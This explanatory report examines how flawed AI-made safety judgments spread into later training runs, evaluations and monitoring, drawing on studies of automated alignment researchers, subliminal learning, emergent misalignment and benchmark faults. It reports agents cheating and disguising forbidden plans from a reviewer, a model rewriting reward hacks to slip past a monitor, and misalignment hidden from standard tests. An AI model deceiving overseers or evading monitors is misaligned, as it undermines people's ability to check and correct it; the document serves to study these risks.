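# Why Flawed AI-Made Safety Judgments Become Harder to Reverse as Later Work Builds on Them

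## What is an AI-made safety judgment, and what does undoing one involve?

Companies that build large AI models make many safety decisions before each release, such as whether a batch of text is fit to train on, whether a test measures what its designers intended, and whether a new training method makes a model more honest. AI systems now make some of these decisions. An *AI-made safety judgment* is a conclusion, reached mostly by an AI system and then acted on by a person or program, about whether a model, method, dataset or test is safe or valid. A chatbot's remark that a dataset looks clean meets this definition only once someone acts on it, for example by training a model on the dataset.

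Once somebody relies on an AI-made safety judgment, other work starts to depend on it, and correcting the judgment means revisiting that work too. Nobody has yet measured how quickly later work builds up on these judgments. The documented cases in AI are training and reward errors, where later work also depends on the original mistake.

### Kinds of judgment

The smallest AI-made safety judgment is a single score. Developers often train a model by rewarding its better answers, and they can use a *grader*, a model that scores another model's outputs, to decide which answers count as better. One wrong score hardly matters, but a grader with a consistent bias pushes the trained model in the same direction thousands of times.

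Data filters act before training starts. *Prophet Arena*, from the Center for AI Safety, summarised experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The experiments used filters to keep harmful information out of pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns, and preliminary results showed safety gains in small models. When a trained classifier does the filtering, every exclusion is an AI-made judgment, and mistakes are hard to spot later because nobody can identify the missing documents by examining the finished model.

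An AI-run audit examines the model itself. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one model invents a scenario that might elicit bad behaviour from the model under test and then talks to it, sometimes over several turns. A judge model then grades the conversation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10. For jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, a clear refusal scored 1 and concrete, usable help scored 8 or more.

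AI research agents also reach conclusions about methods, such as that training on a certain kind of example makes a model lie less. These conclusions are probably reused most widely, because researchers who believe a method works will apply it to other models.

### How far developers delegate

In a study published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues combined several of these judgments in one loop. They built "automated alignment researchers" from Claude Opus 4.8, agents tasked with finding training methods that fix a specific fault in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, the habit of deferring to whatever the user believes.

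Each run began with four agents compiling a survey of the research literature. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel on the same fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor, which was also Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor approved the code only if the training data contained no material from benchmarks (standard test sets) and neither a larger model nor the agent itself had supplied the answers for the model to imitate. A second monitor checked that the paper described what the code did. After approval, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate evaluator then scored the outcome, using a language model to grade free-form answers on some benchmarks. The result went up on a shared forum with a copy of the code, so that the other agents could extend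 it.

People still picked the ten faults, wrote the rules that the monitor enforced, and chose the benchmarks after reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate. They also limited how much a method could reduce general ability, but the limit was loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method still passed because the drops were within the margin of statistical error. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

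The agents did well on the benchmarks. Their leading method beat the untrained model on all ten faults in a test that no agent had seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven faults where people had proposed one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

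Another experiment is closer to how a company might build its next model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early *checkpoint* (a copy saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a standard index of ability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with some 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an AI-run audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The trial shows a weaker model doing most of the work of correcting a stronger one, with success measured by an automated audit. It does not show that Anthropic's released models depend on methods that an AI chose.

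AI also checked the study for cheating. After each run, a monitor searched the agents' transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspicious one in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The methods that the study reports include none of the 39. In its summary, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

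At OpenAI, automated investigators monitor models' reasoning and tool use. If they flag a process, the company halts it unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### How good the judgments are

Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks can measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets errors through. The forum writer frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls measurable tasks "number-go-up tasks" and considers them suitable even for untrusted AIs, since anyone can check the number. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions are hard to reduce to a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep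 working on smarter models.

AI performance differs sharply between the two sorts of task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight open-ended research problems with scored outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with 2.3 times the compute efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Where no score exists, the best evidence comes from testing whether models can predict experts' opinions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked models which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% of 92 pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77%.

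With so few pairs, the uncertainty on each model's score is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's score is hard to distinguish from chance, and nearly all the other models' scores are even harder. Baig and colleagues reconstructed the human figure by drawing a rating for each proposal at random from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion behind the original label, then counting how often the higher rating matched that label. On the 50 pairs where one of these researchers had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance, because the people seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model reasoned in very little text. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

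How often the researchers agreed with one another may matter more than the study's more prominent results. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed their ratings. It reached 77% only after discussion, and after Baig and colleagues had kept only the ratings that researchers called strongly confident and dropped every pair with a gap of less than two points on a five-point scale. The benchmark therefore consists of cases in which experts can agree. For the rest, there is no settled human answer to check an AI against, so a flawed judgment could go unnoticed for a long time. However, TASTE measures a related skill, telling a promising safety project from a weak one, and a model could be poor at that and still judge well whether a particular answer is a lie.

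### Deference

The damage a bad judgment can do depends on who else is checking. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, describes different degrees of reliance on AI. At one end, developers assume that an AI may be working against them and keep enough control to be safe if it is. At the other end is *full deference*, where people use and trust the AI for everything, including building its successors, and would be in trouble if it were badly misaligned. Under *partial deference*, people keep some weak control and hand over certain hard-to-check areas while doing the work in others themselves. Developers can also defer completely on only a few tasks, which Redwood Research expects to be important well before full deference.

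When nobody reviews an AI-made safety judgment, people are deferring to the AI on that one task. The study by Chen and colleagues was tightly controlled, with hidden tests and benchmarks picked by humans, but Claude decided whether to approve each piece of code.

Redwood Research also gives a reason to worry less about early mistakes. If the first AIs that people defer to are good enough, they will improve the alignment and wisdom of the next ones, which will improve their own successors, and errors will shrink with each generation. Redwood calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is unsure how easily developers can get into it. A flawed judgment would be corrected this way only if some later system noticed the flaw, even if the flaw had helped to shape that system.

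### What comes to rest on a judgment

In a hypothetical case, an AI system examines a new grader that scores answers for honesty, finds it reliable, and approves it for use without human checks. But the grader rates long answers as honest more often than it should. A training run uses its scores as rewards, and engineers use it to filter training examples for the next model. Another team builds an evaluation whose pass mark comes from the grader's scores. Finally, the company adopts a policy that any model that passes the evaluation can be released to customers without further review.

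A *dependent* of a judgment is anything built on it that someone would have to redo or recheck if the judgment were withdrawn. The training run, the filter and the evaluation are all dependents of the approval. The policy is also a dependent, though the people who wrote it may never have heard of the grader. It is an *indirect dependent*, which means it rests on the judgment only through other dependents. The next model is also an indirect dependent, because it learns from the examples that the filter let through. A slide that mentions the grader is not a dependent, because only a line of text would need rechecking.

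The *detection lag* is the time between a flawed judgment and the discovery of its flaw. It starts when the grader is approved, before anyone has used it, and the owners of any dependents that appear during the lag have no reason to suspect a flaw. Dependents could have appeared this way even in the short runs of Chen and colleagues. The agents shared results and code throughout each run, but the search for cheating began only after the run ended, so an agent could have extended another agent's dishonest method hours before any monitor flagged it.

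### Stopping, restoring and repairing

If someone finds the fault in the honesty grader, the company can stop using the grader, return to an earlier state, or repair what has been built since. People tend to call all three "rolling back", but they achieve very different things.

Stopping is the quick part, and developers are getting good at it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains that monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of a model in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job themselves. Control Room then receives the job's identifier and refuses its next request for model output. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from permissions that are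 still in temporary storage. If Control Room fails, requests are refused by default.

All of that affects only future output. A halt doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training has adjusted, or any dataset or test that earlier output went into. In the invented case, switching off the grader stops the bad scores, but the trained model is still biased toward long answers. An episode at OpenAI shows the difference between halting something and fixing it, although a flawed AI judgment didn't cause the pause. The company had paused a large training run, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that it restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The pause gave the staff time, but putting those requirements in place was separate work.

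Restoring an earlier state undoes more. If the company kept a checkpoint from before the grader's first use, it can return to that copy, but it loses everything useful the model has learned since. The checkpoint also restores only that one model, so the evaluation's pass mark and the policy remain in place. If the engineers then retrain from the clean copy on the examples the grader selected, they reintroduce the fault.

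Repair means going through the dependents one by one: choosing the training examples again, resetting the pass mark, retraining or at least retesting the model, and checking whether the policy still makes sense. *Reversal* means withdrawing the judgment and making these repairs. Restoring a checkpoint can be one step in a reversal, and is sometimes the step that takes the least work.

*Reversal cost* is the labour, computing, delay and lost use that all this involves at a given date. Part of it comes from finding the dependents. Chen and colleagues tied each approval to one exact version of the code, so that any edit cancels the approval. A reversal also needs links from the cancelled approval to everything that relied on it. For indirect dependents, such as the policy, somebody has to follow those links through several teams.

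The affected work then has to be redone, which can take little effort or a prohibitive amount. Sonnet 5's 2,400 examples would be easy to replace, but repeating a full training run built on them would take far more work.

Rechecking covers the later work that relied on the judgment but may turn out to be fine, and it can be especially expensive when an AI made the judgment. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. They also note that the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. If people have to do the rechecking because the AI's judgment is in doubt, each hour of it costs far more than an hour of the AI work being checked.

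Meanwhile, the company has to work without whatever it has withdrawn. Its policy assumes that it has a reliable honesty evaluation, and it doesn't, so it must either hold back its next model or release it on less evidence.

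## How does a flawed judgment pass into later training runs?

The honesty grader in the hypothetical case rated long answers as honest too often. If nobody notices for a year, that bias can reach the company's later models through rewards, training examples, filters and inherited weights. Two of these routes still pass on the bias after the company switches the grader off.

### From one model to the next

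The first way a flawed judgment affects later training is through rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training procedure in two stages. Developers *fine-tune* a pretrained model, which means training it further on selected examples, in this case ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's answers and an update makes highly rated answers more likely.

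Training combines several signals, so a fault can also come from the balance between them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In the hypothetical case, the honesty grader's scores give the model a habit of writing long answers.

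Developers then reuse what the trained model writes. They fine-tune the next model on its better answers, or turn the answers into *preference data*, which are pairs of answers with a label for the better one. The long answers become examples of good writing. The dataset doesn't include their scores or any record of the grader, so an engineer who inspects it has no particular reason to suspect a problem.

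If engineers also use the grader to select training examples, it discards short honest answers, and the next model learns from a collection in which honesty and length go together. Good examples are missing from that collection, so deleting bad ones won't correct it. The engineers have to go back to the discarded pool, if the company kept it, and select again.

Finally, a new run may start from the earlier model's checkpoint. The new model then starts with the old habit and keeps it unless its own training counteracts it. The new run's data and rewards can be faultless, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

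### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses measurements to trace a harmless fault along most of this path. The company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

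The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had standing instructions to be playful with language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this. To find the other causes, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

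The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI describes a loop in which some of the playful outputs that earn rewards contain the tic, the model produces it more often, developers use the model's outputs for fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the model even more likely to produce it. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

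OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of the creatures. For users who want the goblins back, OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, which works because the habit is still in the model.

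The flaw here was in a reward signal, not in an AI system's conclusion that something was safe, so the case shows only how a flaw of this kind can pass into later training runs. It went undetected for at least four months, and in that time OpenAI began training a model that depended on the faulty reward. The goblins were about as easy to detect as an inherited fault can be, since anyone can count a word. Even so, OpenAI does not separate how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the fine-tuning examples and how much came from other parts of its training. An engineer would need to know this to choose the repair that takes the least work.

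### Traits that a filter cannot find

Some inherited traits, unlike mentions of goblins, can't be found by searching the data for a word. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can acquire a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it.

The researchers instructed or fine-tuned a model to have some trait, such as a love of owls. This "teacher" then produced narrow data: number sequences, computer code, or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal.

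*Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models of a GPT-4.1 teacher mentioned its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time after training only on numbers, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

More worrying traits passed on in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning, which the researchers had filtered to keep only correct and aligned examples. Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the hidden signal by asking language models to classify the data, placing examples in a model's prompt, or reading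 many examples themselves.

The effect depended heavily on the teacher and student having a common origin. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simple version, both models start with the same weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJδ. The dot product of that movement and the teacher's is δᵀJᵀJδ, or |Jδ|², which cannot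 be negative. So the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer, whatever the input is about. If the models start from different weights, they respond differently to the same change, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers a narrower case than the experiments. In a discussion of the study, Cloud and colleagues note that it assumes single training steps, a student that copies the teacher's full output probabilities, and unfiltered data. It doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. They also failed to transmit "wealth-seeking behaviour", and they said that a student trained on owl numbers might also come to like other birds more.

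Favourite animals are simple traits, as the *Nature* version acknowledges, but models can also pass on skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in words, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student model trained on those answers got better at counting letters. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training, stayed at the original 26.6% accuracy.

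### Transfer between different models

Later experiments cast doubt on whether a shared origin is necessary, but not on the finding that it matters a great deal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of the Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama model, from a different family, never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training on the sequences, but did so in a few percent of answers afterward.

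In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested different meanings of "the same model" separately. They used families of small open models whose developers had varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and other features one at a time. For each pairing of teacher and student models, they trained many students under different settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

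| Relation of teacher to student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
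| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Even the result in the last row is well above chance, because chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students above every control. Transfer therefore does occur between unrelated models, and it is usually slight but occasionally large. The large cases matter to a developer who trains one important model and can't rely on getting the median result.

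Researchers still disagree about why transfer is so specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in its internal activity that makes the model express the trait when a researcher adds it artificially. Traits that such steering could not induce, including a love of raccoons and of giraffes, did not pass to students either. The directions also fitted text from the same model better than text from another. Tang and colleagues found the same correlation between steering and transfer, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference.

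Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, that passed preferences to different kinds of model through filtered text. Prose can carry associations that any model could learn, so transfer through prose may have a different cause from transfer through numbers.

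### Cleaning inherited data

A company that found a flaw in an old grader would naturally start by searching its training data for signs of the flaw and deleting the affected examples, as OpenAI did with creature words. The subliminal learning results suggest that deleting every example with a visible sign of the flaw can still leave part of the trait behind, because a flawed model's output may carry the trait even when the content shows no sign of it.

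A safer rule is to sort data by origin and discard everything the flawed model wrote, including the parts that look fine. This requires a record of which model wrote what, and it wastes a lot of good material. A company might therefore prefer to regenerate the data with an unrelated model, which should carry over much less of the original trait but may add flaws of its own. Successive models from a single company are a particular concern because they are likely to share a checkpoint, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably did, and transfer is strongest between models that do.

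Some training methods, such as *on-policy distillation*, leave no teacher-written text to clean, because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues screened the student's text for the animal and words associated with it, but the teacher's preference for it still passed to the student, more consistently and after less training than with number sequences. In one variant, they removed 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation of the student's error, which sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it when teacher and student were the same model.

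These experiments probably overstate the effect in a commercial training run. The students learned from a single biased teacher, while a company's dataset mixes the work of many people and models. That mixing should weaken the effect, but experiments with openly harmful data show that it can also make a problem harder to detect.

### Filtering and corrective training

Once a flaw has entered a model, the most efficient repair is to remove the bad examples from future data and train the existing model on good ones, which can take very few resources. Anthropic calculates that the best set of examples Claude Sonnet 5 found for the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure. In the experiments on small models, the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault.

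Corrective training can appear to remove a flaw that is still in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it, as a developer might, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

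The repaired model looked almost entirely aligned on the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, bad answers were about ten times more frequent. The rate was still only 0.41%, so the repair had removed most of the problem, and a developer might reasonably accept this for a minor fault. But the standard test did not reveal the remaining problem, and a model that answers millions of questions a day would give many bad answers even if the rate were 0.41% only in some contexts.

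A filter that misses some bad training examples may also leave a model that passes every test that doesn't resemble those examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures like those such a filter would leave. When 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversations, GPT-4o seemed aligned in the standard test but gave bad answers 22.3% of the time under the coding format. In another experiment, a fifth of the data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. That model answered general questions well, but when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time.

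Rewriting bad examples may be better than deleting them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that correcting harmful demonstrations reduced misalignment more than deleting them did. For models that were already misaligned, brief training on corrected examples worked better than the same amount of general training. Corrected answers to other medical questions helped about as much as corrected answers to the questions with poisoned answers. If that holds more widely, a company would need to know what kind of mistake its models had learned, but would not have to trace every example that taught it.

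Some evidence from models' weights suggests that new training masks an old change without reversing it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited models' weights directly, in one case to stop a model from refusing requests. Further fine-tuning restored 69% of the lost refusal behaviour but reversed only about 1% of the edit, and no run in the study reversed more than 2%. A flaw produced by training might behave differently from a direct edit, but the result fits with the hidden misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found.

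Rapid recoveries also deserve some suspicion. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few aligned examples removed misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. With response lengths evened out, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The study also questions how robust emergent misalignment is, so it gives reason to doubt alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

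The most encouraging result for this kind of repair comes from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), in which misaligned students learned from an aligned teacher. All three training methods tested brought the students back close to the original model's level. A misaligned teacher, by contrast, passed on only part of its misalignment. The study suggests that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, good behaviour is easier to restore than to damage in models that were originally well trained. That would not help a company whose flawed judgment had affected the original safety training.

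### Returning to a checkpoint

If developers restore a copy of the model saved before it learned the fault, they don't have to wonder whether corrective training went deep enough. Restoring a copy can also be quick. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It still had a working earlier version, and the update had been fully in use for only three days.

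A company that goes back to an earlier copy of a model sometimes loses little useful training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes how researchers saved copies of large open models while teaching them to write insecure code, then looked for the last copy that showed no broader misalignment. In the five reported runs where misalignment appeared, it came late enough that this copy had already acquired between 75% and 100% of the coding skill.

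However, that training lasted only 40 steps, and the researchers knew which fault to test for. The honesty grader's bias would enter with the first rewards, alongside everything useful that the training taught, so no late checkpoint would have the useful skills without the bias. A checkpoint saved before the grader was first used may also be built on a model with another fault that nobody has found yet.

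### Retraining from the start

Training a new model from random weights prevents it from inheriting anything through checkpoints. It should also weaken subliminal transfer from any old data that remains, since the new model doesn't share its starting weights with the model that wrote the data. Of the three repairs, this one removes the most, but it is also the most burdensome because the company must repeat the whole training run and do without the model for months.

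Developers do repeat parts of training when the question seems important enough. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant after discovering an error in its reinforcement learning, to see whether the error had changed the model. It did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It settled on adding a line to a prompt to address GPT-5.5's goblins, which was surely the sensible choice for a quirk of style.

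Even a completely new training run can fix a flawed judgment only if the company corrects the grader and uses new examples, or at least a new selection from the old ones. If the company uses an existing model to write the examples, it has to decide which of its models it trusts to write them.

### Are inherited flaws hard to fix?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raises this difficulty in the same review, which concerns OpenAI's accidental grading of models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). He is "moderately concerned" that problems in future models will be hard to fix, because developers rely substantially on earlier, flawed models to train them. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on their predecessors' outputs, so if a model leaves important things out of its written reasoning, later models could learn to do the same. Staff would then find it very hard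 to work out what had happened to the earlier models.

Redwood Research's review gives about a 3% chance that the accident taught the affected models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their reasoning. One possible consequence is that misalignment spreads to later models through training data. The review largely agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, so the concern about later models inheriting flaws is more about a pattern of development than about this one mistake. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* predicts that the behaviour of present models will carry over into future ones by default.

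In experiments by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, however, training on a few thousand examples corrected most of what an audit found wrong with an early Opus 4.8 checkpoint. If this works generally, it may hardly matter where a bad habit came from, and a developer could let faults accumulate over several generations and train them out at the end.

This optimism is well supported for faults that somebody has already defined and can measure. Anthropic points out that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. It also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a corrected model would normally go through next. This second gap matters more for whether later models inherit a flaw, because a correction that fades would have to be repeated in each generation.

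Shlegeris's worry applies best to faults that nobody has defined. The optimistic results offer little reassurance about these, because corrective training needs a defined target. If developers train only against the misbehaviour that their monitors catch, they may also reward the model for misbehaving in ways the monitors miss. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a known fault can become unknown in this way, surviving only in contexts that the tests leave out.

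The honesty grader falls in between. Its bias would be easy to train away once somebody thought to compare honesty scores with answer length. Until then, the company would be using the same grader to check its fixes, and long-winded models would keep scoring well on honesty.

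## How do evaluations and monitoring come to rest on an earlier judgment?

The company in the hypothetical case also uses its honesty grader to test finished models. Suppose the pass mark is 80 out of 100 and the company has tested six models over a year. The latest scored 84, so the company released it and described it as more honest than its predecessor, which scored 81. Once staff notice that the grader gives longer answers higher scores, they can't tell whether the newer model is more honest or only wordier. To find out, they need a better grader and the old models' answers, which may not have been kept.

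### How a test acquires dependents

Developers often decide in advance which benchmark score will trigger a safety measure. If the benchmark makes models look weaker than they are, the measure will be triggered too late. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, and the company chose benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached those scores. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could do the job.

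Developers also assess new models by comparing them with old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, partly because the company had already given Claude Fable 5 that rating and found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. Anthropic also chose the model's protections against chemical and biological misuse after finding that Opus 5 posed no more risk than Claude Mythos 5. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of another Anthropic system card, quotes that card as saying that the company's risk assessment "remains unchanged" from the one for Claude Mythos Preview. These comparisons save a lot of work, and Anthropic also runs new tests on each model. But if the assessment of Fable 5 proved wrong, the company would have to reconsider Opus 5 too.

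Safety arguments cite monitors as well as tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview describes a trial of a key part of the system that watches reinforcement learning for reward hacks, tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly. That part detected about 90% of the sample hacks often enough to class them as a severe issue. It missed, for example, a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it. Staff then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught. No hack escaped that classification after a single rewrite, but about 40% did when the model had up to 50 tries and could read the monitor's reasoning.

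Anthropic concluded that the monitor gives a strong but imperfect view of reward hacking, and used this to support a broader conclusion that the training process does a moderately good job of reducing risk. It also argued that earlier models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals while in use, so a similar training process is unlikely to produce them now. Anthropic gave this second argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than previous releases.

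A test can also lose its value when developers train a model to pass it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping its main audits and monitors out of training. When an audit reveals a problem, staff build a small separate test that reproduces it, and they write the corrective training data separately from both. They can then still use the original audit to check whether the correction worked.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

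SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, shows what happens when a widely used test turns out to be faulty. People made the original judgment in this case. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the ones that passed in August 2024. Developers soon reported scores on it with most major releases. It measured autonomous software engineering, a skill OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities.

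On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that others do the same. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

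The audit covered only problems that had given o3 trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the 500 even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs its own tests of models, had put the error rate at 5 to 10%.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Memorization raises scores while the faulty tests lower them, so no single adjustment can correct the old results. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it is unclear how much of that rise came from better programming.

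The scores have remained in use since OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published five months later, still has a section on them, and Epoch AI still displays results even though it labels the benchmark "Flawed". Keeping scores comparable can take a lot of work even when nobody has withdrawn the test. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software and token limits it uses to run the benchmark, which raised scores significantly. It had to retest key models, and its default graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

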